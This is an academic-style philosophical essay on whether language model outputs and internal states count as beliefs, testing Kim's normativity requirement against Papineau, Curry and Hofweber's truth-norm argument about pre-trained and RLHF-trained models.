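# Whether language model outputs count as beliefs under norms of rationality

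## Outputs, beliefs and the norms that apply to belief

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Asked "What is the capital of France?", any current model answers "Paris". When a person gives this answer, listeners normally take it to express a belief. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model's answer also expresses one, and about what would settle the question. One proposal goes back to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued in 1988 that output cannot consist of beliefs unless it is subject to evaluation by norms of rationality, which are standards for how beliefs ought to relate to evidence and to one another. The dispute matters in practice because researchers define deception and sycophancy in models partly by what the models believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that such categories are useful only if attributed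 beliefs help to predict what a model does.

### How a model arrives at "Paris"

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The program turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in the largest. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "money". These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. The program uses the activations at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text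 until a stop marker comes up.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A system that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to a given prompt every time. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be picked, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

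The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its computation, to raise the probability of whichever token came next in a very large body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of good answers (one example in Zeng and colleagues pairs a question about the capital of the United States with "Washington, DC"). People then say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores.

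This last stage changes what the probabilities measure. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares models by perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. Pre-trained models gave human writing and their own writing nearly the same perplexity, as expected if they estimate how people write. Post-trained models gave their own writing a very low perplexity and human writing a markedly higher one. So the probability a pre-trained model assigns to "Paris" is roughly an estimate of how people continue after such a question, while in a post-trained model it also reflects what the raters liked.

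### Four places to look for the belief

The question of what a model believes about Paris could refer to several things. The most visible is the sampled sentence, but it depends partly on chance. At a high temperature, the same model given the same prompt may occasionally produce "Lyon" instead of "Paris", even though the activations behind its first word are the same. It would be odd to say that the model's belief about France had changed between samples.

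Token probabilities are not degrees of belief, although they are more promising candidates than sampled outputs because they do not change from one draw to the next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a degree of belief applies to a whole proposition, and that a token's probability concerns how likely it is to appear in a text. For example, "a" and "home" can also follow "The capital of France is" in a good sentence, so they take some probability away from "Paris" without reflecting any doubt about which city is the capital.

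A model asked how sure it is that Paris is the capital of France may write "99 per cent". That figure is about the proposition, as a degree of belief would be, but it is also sampled text like any other output. It might be a report of some state of the model, or it might only reproduce the way people talk about well-known facts.

A belief is a state, and a sentence on a screen can at best express one, so many researchers look for beliefs in the activations behind these outputs. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information such as truth or falsity from the activations. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) shows why one might want evidence from both outputs and activations, since a sentence and the state behind it can disagree. The models in that study, which came from three families and had between 0.6 and 120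 billion parameters, tended to deny that they were sentient. Classifiers trained to detect their "underlying beliefs" indicated that the denials were sincere. Still, calling what the classifier reads a belief assumes an answer to the question about Paris, and the classifier's accuracy does not settle that question.

### What a belief is, and what it is not

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude a person has when they take something to be the case or regard it as true. What the person takes to be true is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same belief. Belief in this sense doesn't imply hesitation or reflection, since people believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), in the Open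 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines it in the same way and adds that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, which many take to unify the category.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One common way to interpret the number is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for the ticket. Two complications will matter for models. First, a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France differs from a belief that the chance of Paris being in France is 99 per cent, which is a full belief about a probability. Second,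 it is unclear whether a high enough credence amounts to belief. Many people feel that someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

Assertion is claiming that something is the case. People can assert things they don't believe, as liars do, and they never assert most of what they believe. A person can also utter a meaningful sentence without asserting it. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished judging a thought to be true from merely entertaining it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates the parallel point about speech with a conditional. Someone who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella sellers in the street has not asserted that it is raining. Williams and Bayne (2024) give starker examples in *Chatting with Bots*. A person who says "N'djamena is the capital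 of Chad" to test a microphone asserts nothing, and neither do ants that happen to trace the same words in sand.

Williams and Bayne find considerations for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. Post-training can give a model's sentences the function of informing people, and chatbots will defend, explain or retract a claim when challenged. The objections are that chatbots lack understanding, lack the necessary beliefs and intentions, do not track what their listeners think, and are not subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". This debate is of limited help with the Paris case. On one of the main accounts listed by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), an assertion is an act whose role is to express belief, so we would need to know about the chatbot's beliefs before we could say whether it asserts anything.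 *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people gain knowledge from a sentence simply because some information state reliably caused it, whatever attitudes preceded it. If that is right, people could learn geography from a chatbot that has no beliefs and makes no assertions.

Imagining is closer to belief than assertion is, because imagining and believing are both states that represent things as being a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imagination, to imagine that something is so, in the sense relevant here, is to regard it as fictional. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a man who imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant. He is not, and there is nothing wrong with his imagining it, but he would be mistaken if he believed it. Similarly, if a language model writes a story in which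 Lyon is the capital of France, few readers would count the false sentence as an error. Evidence that a model represents Paris as the capital is therefore not yet evidence that it believes this.

The simplest argument that language models have beliefs is that they reliably answer questions about capitals, so they know what the capitals are, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Hofweber and colleagues reject the step from reliable answers to knowledge. People can learn things from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows them. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals went by in the night, but nobody supposes that the snow knows about the animals. Reliable answers show that people can learn from the model. For the model to have a belief, it would also have to be in a state of believing.

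### The norms

A false belief is a defective one. This is the truth norm, and it marks belief off from most other attitudes. Philosophers often put it in terms of direction of fit: a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas with a desire, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, "it is the world that is supposed to conform to the attitude". Someone who wants Lyon to be the capital makes no mistake by wanting it. Someone who believes that it is the capital does, however pleasant the belief. (Whether anything in a language model is supposed to be true in this way is a matter of dispute.)

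Beliefs should also fit the evidence, which is different from being true. A pupil whose atlas contains a misprint may have good reason to believe that Lyon is the capital of France. A pupil who chooses Paris by sticking a pin in a map has a true belief but no evidence for it.

Then there is coherence, a demand on the beliefs that someone holds at one time. For full beliefs it means logical consistency: one ought not to believe both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Some philosophers add that whoever believes P, and believes that P implies Q, ought to believe Q. For credences, coherence means obedience to the axioms of probability, from which it follows that

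cr(not-p) = 1 − cr(p).

A person with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not is incoherent, because the two credences must sum to 1. A coherent set of beliefs can still be entirely false. Philosophers also disagree about whether coherence is a separate demand of rationality, or whether a person who responded properly to the evidence would be coherent anyway.

Revision concerns change over time. On the Bayesian view, someone who learns E should move the credence in a hypothesis H to the value it had conditional on E:

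cr_new(H) = cr(E | H) × cr(H) / cr(E).

In the restaurant example, a person has a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open, then sees that its lights are off. Beforehand, they thought the lights were 10 per cent likely to be off if the restaurant was open and 80 per cent likely if it was closed, so their credence that the lights would be off was 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.275. Their credence that the restaurant is open should now fall to 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27. If they keep it at 0.75, their credences may be coherent at each moment, but they have failed to update correctly on the evidence.

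These norms are all claims about what ought to happen. Psychology might establish that people who believe P, and believe that P implies Q, typically come to believe Q. Someone who fails to draw that conclusion is an exception to the regularity and has also violated the norm.

### Arational and irrational

Something can fail to be rational in two ways. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because a norm of rationality applies to him and he violates it. A toaster is arational. It has no beliefs, so the norms of rationality do not apply to it. Other standards do, since a toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster. In a thin sense of the word, one could call a device "rational" whenever it does what it is supposed to do, but Hofweber and colleagues set that sense aside. Rationality in the sense used here depends on whether the internal states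 that lead to behaviour stand in the right relations to evidence and to each other.

Suppose a model says that Paris is the capital of France but, when the user rewords the question, says that it is not. This contradiction could be a failure of rationality, as it would be in a person who believed both statements, or it could be more like a toaster burning toast, a malfunction to which norms of rationality don't apply. We can't tell which from the transcript alone.

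For this reason Hofweber and colleagues divide the problem into three questions and take them in a fixed order:

1. Does the model have internal states of the right kind, such as beliefs, that are candidates for rational evaluation?
2. Do norms of rationality apply to those states?
3. Does the model meet the norms that apply?

Experiments that count a model's contradictions, or compare its stated probabilities with how often it is right, bear most directly on the last of these questions. We can call their results rational or irrational only if we assume that the answers to the earlier questions are yes. If Kim was right, the first two questions are less separate than they look in the list, because a state to which no norm of rationality applies is not a belief.

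## Kim's argument that belief requires norms of rationality

Kim made his claim about belief during a dispute over what epistemology, the theory of knowledge, ought to study. Since Descartes, epistemologists had mostly asked which beliefs people are justified in holding. Descartes tried to answer by starting from beliefs that nobody could doubt and deriving the rest from them. In his 1969 essay *Epistemology Naturalized*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine called this a lost cause. Rudolf Carnap had come closest to defining words for physical things in terms of sensory experience, but had not succeeded. Hume had shown long before that no set of observations logically implies a scientific theory. Quine suggested that philosophers settle for psychology. A psychologist would treat a human being as a physical system and study how its input, such as patterns of light on the retina, leads to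 its output, a description of the world.

Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, agreed that nobody can deduce science from sensations. But he argued that Descartes's method was only one way to answer the question about justification, and that Quine wanted to drop the question altogether. If it has no answer, Kim asked, why should epistemologists take up psychology rather than hydrodynamics or ornithology? Quine described his programme as a study of how evidence relates to theory, but Kim objected that it would instead study how sensory stimulation causes theory. The laws by which light on the retina causes a description of the world may vary from species to species, but if a wet pavement is evidence of rain, it is evidence for any creature that sees it.

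A follower of Quine could answer that the old epistemology and the new psychology still share a subject because both study beliefs, though psychologists ask what caused them and epistemologists ask whether they are justified. Kim tries to rebut this answer with his argument about belief.

### The argument step by step

Kim borrows Quine's word "output", but uses it to mean both what a subject says and the representations of the world the subject forms. His argument runs roughly as follows.

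1. Anyone who studies how a subject's input leads to its output has to find out what the output is. If the output is a picture of the world, this means attributing beliefs to the subject.
2. To attribute beliefs, one has to interpret the subject's speech and attitudes together.
3. Interpretation cannot begin unless the interpreter assumes that the subject's beliefs and other attitudes are largely rational and coherent, because a belief has its content partly in virtue of its evidential relations to other attitudes.
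4. Therefore, output that is not subject to evaluation by norms of rationality does not consist of beliefs.

The idea that we must interpret a speaker's words and attitudes together comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on "radical interpretation", the task of understanding a speaker from scratch. Suppose a traveller meets a man whose language nobody has recorded. The man says "tolo" whenever it rains, so the traveller guesses that the word means "it is raining". But the same behaviour fits another theory, on which "tolo" means "it is dry" and the man believes the weather is dry whenever it rains. The traveller can dismiss this theory only by assuming that the man's beliefs about the weather respond to what he sees and feels. Without some assumption like this, the traveller could assign any meaning to any word by attributing a strange enough belief to the man.

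The claim about content goes further, since it concerns what makes a belief the particular belief it is. Someone might say "Paris is the capital of France" but also say that Paris is a river, that France has never had a government, and that no facts about France could bear on the question. At some point we would stop thinking he believes that Paris is the capital of France, even though he says so. To have that belief, a person must treat some things as evidence for it and draw some conclusions from it. Kim follows Davidson in holding that beliefs form a network held together by evidential relations.

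Kim concludes that the phrase "rational belief" is in a sense redundant, because every belief must meet some minimal standards of rationality. He does not say what these standards are, and he thinks his argument does not depend on what they are.

### Largely rational, or open to evaluation

In that passage Kim moves between two conditions. The first, minimal rationality, is that a believer's attitudes must in fact be largely rational and coherent. The second, which we can call Kim's requirement, is that the output must be subject to evaluation by norms of rationality. The two are easy to confuse, but an output can be subject to these norms and still violate them, just as a pupil who fails an examination is still subject to the examiners' standards.

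Kim's requirement that beliefs be subject to norms of rationality is weaker than minimal rationality, which requires attitudes to be largely rational. A model might name Paris as the capital of France and a few minutes later place the French government in Lyon. If it contradicts itself in this way on a third of the topics a user raises, it is doubtful whether its attitudes, if it has any, are largely rational. But the user already applies the norm of consistency to its answers when she calls them contradictory. So the model can meet Kim's requirement even when its minimal rationality is in doubt, at least if the user's verdict is enough to make the answers "subject to" the norm. The reverse is impossible, because attitudes cannot be rational unless norms of rationality apply to them. A high rate of contradiction therefore counts directly only against minimal rationality.

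Kim thought he could defend the weaker condition without settling how rational a believer has to be. He argued that attributing beliefs involves evaluating them throughout. An interpreter assumes at the start that the subject is rational, but she also has to keep assessing each belief she proposes to attribute against the others and against the evidence. If the man says "tolo" on a dry day, the traveller must decide whether to revise the translation or suppose that the man is mistaken, joking or lying. To decide, she asks what it would have been reasonable for him to think, given what he could see.

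Unlike the traveller, users of a language model that writes English take the meanings of its words for granted, because people already share the language. If a third of the man's statements seemed to contradict the others, the traveller would sooner suspect her translation than the man. When a model contradicts itself, the contradiction is easy to spot and nobody explains it away by reinterpreting the words, so we have to attribute it to incoherent beliefs, to something like role-play, or to the absence of beliefs.

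### What "subject to" demands

Kim's requirement would exclude almost nothing if being subject to evaluation only meant that someone could call an output wrong or inconsistent. A teacher can mark a calculator wrong if it displays 54 for 7 × 8, and a reader can call an almanac inconsistent if it gives two different times for the same sunset. Both would then meet the requirement. That would not make them believers, since the requirement is only a necessary condition for belief, but it would leave the requirement no help in deciding whether language model outputs count as beliefs.

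Quine's later views show how thin such evaluation can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology*, he later insisted that his programme had "naturalized, not dropped" the normative. He compared normative epistemology to engineering, where a way of forming theories is good if it leads to truth or successful prediction, much as a bridge design is good if the bridge stands. We can judge a thermometer by the same standard, which is close to the thin sense of "rational" that Hofweber and colleagues set aside.

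Kim might instead mean that violating a norm has to count as irrational, as a contradiction does in a person but not in an almanac. That wouldn't help us test whether a model has beliefs, because we would need to know that already before we could call its contradictions irrational.

Kim describes a believer as a being whose output is "regulated and constrained by norms of rationality", and he adds that these norms typically constrain attitudes in virtue of their contents. On this reading, what a believer thinks about one matter depends on the evidence and on what she thinks about other matters, because of what those thoughts are about. If someone points out that she believes two conflicting times for the same sunset, she will normally give one up or look for an explanation. An almanac that lists both times will go on listing them until an editor corrects it. A calculator's results follow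 the rules of arithmetic, but its earlier results don't serve as evidence for its later ones.

This reading excludes the calculator and the almanac without assuming anything about their beliefs. Researchers can also test a model against it by checking whether the model changes an answer because of that answer's bearing on another. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots retract claims when challenged. This is some evidence that they make such changes, although a chatbot might also retract a claim merely because the user objected. The reading creates a difficulty for Kim, however, because a system whose output responds to evidence in this way will usually be fairly rational in fact. His requirement is therefore closer to minimal rationality than he suggested.

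Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, considers whom the norms bind in response to Timothy Schroeder's objection to Davidson. Schroeder argues that Davidson's theory makes believers necessarily rational but does not imply that they ought to be. Curry replies that, for Davidson, the "ought" applies to interpreters. They ought to make the subject as intelligible as they can, and what the subject believes depends on the interpretation they ought to give. If Curry reads Davidson correctly, a language model could have beliefs without being obliged to be consistent, and the norms would bind the people who interpret it.

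### Two objections that Kim considers

The epistemologist Robert Audi suggested an objection to Kim. Perhaps we have to assume that people are rational in order to find out what they believe, but that would be a fact about our methods and would not show that the concept of belief is normative. Kim answers that he can leave this issue aside, because a psychologist who follows Quine has to find out which beliefs people form, and to do so she has to judge how rational the candidate beliefs would be. She therefore cannot do her work without normative concepts.

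This succeeds as an answer to Quine. It does much less to show that output to which no norms apply is not belief, which is the claim that bears on language models. An engineer could grant that she can tell what a model believes only by treating it as rational, and still hold that whether it has beliefs doesn't depend on what she can tell. Kim says in passing that the rationality assumption is not only about how we find out about beliefs, but he gives no separate argument for this in his reply. He could have drawn one from Davidson's view of content, on which evidential relations help make a belief the belief it is. If that view is right, a state without any such relations has no content to discover. The answer to Audi would then depend on Davidson's view, which Kim does not defend against its rivals in his short paper.

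Kim also argues against trying to avoid the problem by studying brain states without mentioning beliefs. If scientists identify the relevant brain states by their correlation with beliefs, they still have to find out what the beliefs are, which requires interpretation. If they leave beliefs out altogether, it is unclear what their work has to do with knowledge.

Researchers who study language models can try this more easily than neurophysiologists can, because they can record every activation. They can train a probe for truth on sentences they have labelled true or false, but the labels reflect what the researchers know about the world. To say that the probe detects what the *model* takes to be true, they need a further reason, for instance that the model's answers and choices vary with the probe's reading as a person's would with a belief. They are then interpreting the model, as Kim would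 have predicted. They could instead choose the other side of his dilemma and use activations only to predict text. An engineer may not mind Kim's complaint that this has nothing to do with knowledge, but she could no longer say that a model had lied, if lying means asserting what one does not believe.

But Kim's dilemma leaves out the possibility of a theory that uses only causes and functions to determine which physical states are beliefs and what they are about. A scientist with such a theory could identify beliefs in a brain or a computer without first interpreting anyone's speech on the assumption that the speaker is rational.

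### Papineau's denial that belief has norms of its own

The philosopher David Papineau favours a theory of this kind. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), he accepts that people often ought to have true beliefs. Doctors, for example, ought to find out how to cure diseases. But he argues that this duty is moral, and that it no more shows that belief has a special normativity than the duty to drive carefully shows that cars do. Where nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value is at stake, he sees nothing wrong with a false belief, such as one about how many blades of grass are on his lawn. He also gives the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, skips the test and goes on believing that he is healthy.

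We would call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this to calling a chess move weak. The verdict presupposes that the game is worth winning, and a player with good reason to let her opponent win does nothing wrong by making the weak move.

Papineau's opponents think that norms enter earlier than this, because norms make belief what it is. Papineau distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the first, which Kim's argument mainly relies on, norms give beliefs their contents. In the second, norms distinguish believing from other attitudes such as desiring and hoping. Papineau answers the first by pointing to theories that explain content by causes or by history, and he refers to an earlier paper for the details. Most of his chapter deals with the second. He thinks that biological design can distinguish believing from other attitudes without norms. On his account, a desire's function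 is to bring about a particular result, such as getting food. A belief's function is to carry information that helps whichever desires are active to select actions that will satisfy them. These functions don't imply anything about what anyone ought to believe. Natural selection has also given people hormones that make them aggressive in competition, but that doesn't mean they ought to be aggressive.

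Papineau describes a community of "schmelievers". Like our beliefs, their states are prompted by perception and guide their actions. These states also have the function of tracking the truth. But the community has no general requirement that they be true, and its members are not sensitive to one. Papineau says that a schmeliever who is wrong about the blades of grass has done nothing wrong.

Kim can accept much of this. He claims that beliefs must be open to rational evaluation. A chess move is weak by the standards of chess even when the player ought to lose, and John's belief is likewise badly supported, however much good it does him. The schmelievers are not a counterexample either. To find out what they take to be the case, an interpreter would have to compare their states with what they perceive and how they act, and she could do this even if they had never heard of a norm of truth.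 Papineau gives us a reason not to build awareness of a norm, or an obligation to follow one, into Kim's requirement.

Towards the end of his chapter, Papineau also imagines schmelievers with no inclination to match their beliefs to the evidence. He says that humans perhaps cannot help doing this, but they cannot help blinking either, and it does not follow that they ought to blink. Kim's argument is stronger here. Papineau himself holds that beliefs can guide action successfully only if relevant evidence controls them. States that did not respond to evidence at all could not perform the function he assigns to belief, and it is hard to see what would give them one content rather than another. Kim and Papineau still disagree about what makes a state a belief with a certain content. Kim thinks evidential relations are part of what does, while Papineau thinks the state's function does, and that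 responding to evidence is how the state performs that function.

### Curry's case against norms of attribution

Curry starts much closer to Davidson. He agrees that people have beliefs only in relation to someone's interpretation of them, but he denies that any norm of interpretation is built into belief. His central example is a woman in a small Catholic parish. She attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but she also tells her Bible study group that she is not sure about Easter. The priest and the deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but the priest says she believes in the resurrection and the deacon says she does not.

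According to Davidson, at least one of them must be mistaken, because both ought to look for the interpretation that makes her most intelligible, and that interpretation settles what she believes. Other philosophers have proposed different norms. Daniel Dennett would ask which interpretation best predicts her behaviour, and Bruno Mölder would appeal to the standards of the community. Curry objects that people attribute beliefs not only to predict and explain what others do, but also to judge them, to keep them in line or to manage the impression they make. He also cites psychological research on how attributions vary between cultures and social groups. For example, people seem to have more nuanced models of what members of their own group believe than of what outsiders believe. He sees no reason to think that a single norm governs all these attributions.

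On Curry's account, a belief attribution is true when the person's dispositions match the attributor's own model of the belief. The priest and the deacon have different models, so both are right, much as the same raspberry may be dull red to a person and bright red to a bear. One model may be more useful, but that does not make the other attribution false. Similarly, a user who judges a chatbot by its answers and an engineer who judges it by the code it writes might attribute opposite beliefs to it without either being mistaken.

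Curry considers a worry about this. If the priest counted people as believing in the resurrection when they supported the right football team and kept a straight face as his toupee slipped, why would that be a model of belief rather than of comradeship? Curry replies that people don't in fact use models this odd, because social pressure keeps their models useful. He adds that the most useful models pick out dispositions to act in ways that would achieve the person's goals if the world were as she takes it to be.

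But a fit between actions, goals and beliefs is itself a standard of rationality. Curry thinks evolution and culture happen to have made our models conform to it. A defender of Kim can say that a model which did not conform at all would no longer be a model of belief, and the football example seems to support this. Curry also allows that any useful interpretation makes its subject intelligible to some degree. He objects to Davidson's demand that interpreters make the subject as intelligible as possible, but Kim asked only for a minimum. Curry therefore gives good reason to doubt that there is always one correct account of what someone believes, but weaker reason to doubt Kim's requirement.

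### The argument applied to language models

To reach a conclusion about language models, we need to add a premise that Kim leaves implicit, linking the beliefs an interpreter can attribute to a system with the beliefs the system actually has. Accounts of belief differ on premises 2, 3 and 4 of this fuller argument.

1. *To say what a model believes, one has to attribute beliefs with particular contents to it.* No account of belief disputes this. Researchers who only want to predict a model's text can avoid the whole argument by not asking what it believes.

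2. *To attribute beliefs to a model, one has to interpret its text and its attitudes together.* People who think of beliefs as internal representations can reject this. In their view a belief is a state with a certain role inside the system, and a good probe might find it even when the text is misleading. Curry leaves room for such a view. He distinguishes the attitudes that people attribute to each other in everyday life from the "cognitive states of belief" that some scientists posit, and he thinks there is a single fact about whether a system has the latter.

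3. *Interpretation requires the assumption that the model's attitudes are largely rational, because evidential relations help to fix their contents.* Papineau would dispute the reason given here, since he thinks that causes or history can fix content. Dispositional accounts put pressure on the premise from another side. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in ways that fit a stereotype of that belief. A stereotype might include some irrational habits, so a model could fit many such stereotypes without being coherent overall.

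4. *If nobody could interpret a model's states in this way, they are not beliefs.* This is the added premise. Interpretationists accept it, because for them having a belief consists in being open to such an interpretation. Anyone who identifies beliefs with internal states, whether by their role or by their biological function, will side with Audi and say that a belief could exist even if no interpreter could identify it.

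5. *So if norms of rationality do not apply to a model's output or to the states behind it, the model has no beliefs and its output expresses none.* One can accept this conclusion without the premises about interpretation. Hofweber and colleagues argue from the truth norm instead, and they look for its source in how developers train the model.

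## Whether a language model's states are supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues start from the slogan that belief aims at truth, which most philosophers of belief accept in some form. Bernard Williams used it in his 1973 paper "Deciding to Believe" to explain why people cannot form beliefs at will. Suppose someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that Lyon is the capital of France. She can imagine at will that it is, but she cannot believe it at will, though she may badly want to. If she could, and knew that she had chosen the belief for the money, she could hardly go on treating it as her view of how things are.

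In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman tried to explain what it means for belief to aim at truth. He pointed out that believing and imagining both involve treating a proposition as true, and argued that they differ in purpose. Someone who believes a proposition accepts it in order to get the matter right, whereas someone who imagines it may be playing a game or planning a novel. On Velleman's account, the believer need not have this purpose in mind, as long as the parts of her mind that form and revise her beliefs work to keep them true. His account therefore allows that a machine with no conscious purposes could have states that aim at truth.

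The contrast with imagining is not quite so simple, because people can also get things wrong when they imagine. A reader who pictures Sherlock Holmes living in Oxford has misremembered the stories. In *Belief-Like Imagining and Correctness*, Chasid (2021) explains such errors by saying that we direct our imaginings at an imaginary world and assess whether they are true there, but he denies that they are literally correct or incorrect. Similarly, a model whose story makes Lyon the capital of France and then puts the French parliament in Paris may have spoiled the story without making a mistake about France.

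### Correctness and obligation

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, aiming at truth is supposed to be part of what a belief is, and enough to distinguish believing from desiring and imagining. Since the late 1990s, some philosophers have said that belief aims at knowledge instead. Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, notes that people sometimes present the slogan that belief aims at truth as a truism and sometimes as an essential feature of belief, which are very different claims.

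A norm can be part of a concept without obliging anyone to follow it. A chess move can be weak even when the player ought to lose, and a false belief might likewise be incorrect simply because of what "belief" means. A stronger view is that a person ought to believe something only if it is true. Papineau uses the example of the blades of grass on his lawn to argue against this stronger view.

Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, rejects both views. She finds it more plausible that belief is like a liquid's temperature, which doesn't depend on anyone's rules, than like being offside in football, which partly does. She still thinks people have real obligations about what to believe, but she doubts that these could come from the nature of belief, since "the mind is too unruly to be its own lawbook". She raises the same objection to theories on which belief merely has a function.

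The merely conceptual norm doesn't help with language models by itself, because we would have to classify a state as a belief before we could apply the norm to it. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this circularity by looking for the standard in how the state came about.

### The argument about pre-trained models

Their argument that pre-trained models do not generally have beliefs goes roughly like this:

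1. A belief is a state that is correct only if it is true.
2. The standard of correctness for a state depends on its function, which is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do when things go well.
3. The internal states of a pre-trained model are supposed to help it predict text, because that is what the training is for.
4. A false representation of the world can do this as well as a true one.
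5. So truth is not the standard of correctness for these states, and they are not beliefs.

Suppose developers train a model only on medical books written before 1600, which attribute fevers to an imbalance of the four humours. A model whose internal states represent fevers this way will predict the books well. If it represented fevers as the result of infection, it would predict them less well, unless it also represented what the writers believed. By the standard of prediction, the first model's false representation of fevers is not an error.

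Hofweber and colleagues grant that the model's states can represent the world, but deny that they are supposed to represent it truly. They conclude that pre-trained models are arational. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. On his view, people mostly use the models to generate fictitious members of this class.

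One can reject the first premise. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), whose authors include Hase and Bansal from Hofweber's group, draws on a definition of belief that doesn't mention a truth norm. It requires an informational state that is separate from any motivational state, can combine with other states, and has some minimal structure. One reason the paper gives for such an undemanding definition is that stricter ones exclude many beliefs that real people hold. A pre-trained model might well have states that fit this definition. But a person who imagines that Lyon is the capital seems to have such a state too, so the definition would need a further condition to separate belief from imagination.

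The third premise is more doubtful. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for reproducing rather than for being right, but being right about where the lions were helped them to reproduce. The same worry comes up in teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the objection that models are trained only to predict words, so their states seem not to have the function of representing the world. But a heart's function is to pump blood, although hearts evolved because they helped animals to reproduce. A state inside a model could likewise have the function of keeping track of capital cities, because this helps the model to predict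 text.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how learning to predict text could lead a model to register whether statements are true. The researchers trained a toy model with a single layer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. In such data, if a text has just called Lyon the capital of France, its next statement is more likely to be false, so a model can predict better if it registers whether the earlier statement was true. The toy model compared the attribute it expected with the one that appeared in the text. Matches and mismatches produced different patterns of activation, which a linear classifier could tell apart.

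If larger models do something similar, the fourth premise is not true of all their states. A state that registered "Paris is the capital of France" as false would be performing its function badly. But the model also uses this state to continue a false text with more falsehoods, so its output still isn't supposed to be true. And because the old medical books all contain the doctrine of the humours, the same mechanism would presumably register that doctrine as true. The state would track what otherwise reliable authors agree on, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues are therefore right that predicting text does not in general require a model's states to be true, but they have not ruled out that it requires this of some states.

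### Training that rewards true answers

In post-training, people rate a model's answers, and a rater who knows the capital of France will mark down "Lyon". Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained for truthfulness in this way can acquire the function of producing true text, and that if its internal states cause that text in the right way, being true becomes part of the states' function too. They include models trained on human ratings, but acknowledge the difficulty that these ratings depend on what the raters believe to be true.

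A language model's states could still be supposed to be true even if they depend on what its raters believe. A child who learns geography at school also depends on what the teacher believes. If the teacher thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the child ends up with a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about the teacher. Whether the same holds for a model depends on whether we should treat a wrong rating as an error or as an instruction.

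In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that uses their ratings. They might extend the designers' own judgments about what the outputs should be, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the model behaves. Suppose a rater approves "Sydney" as the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" If ratings are evidence, the rating is misleading and the model has learned something wrong. If raters have authority, "Sydney" is what the model is supposed to say. If raters stand in for the designers, the rating is wrong only if the designers would have rejected the answer, so the answer's truth matters only if the designers care about it.

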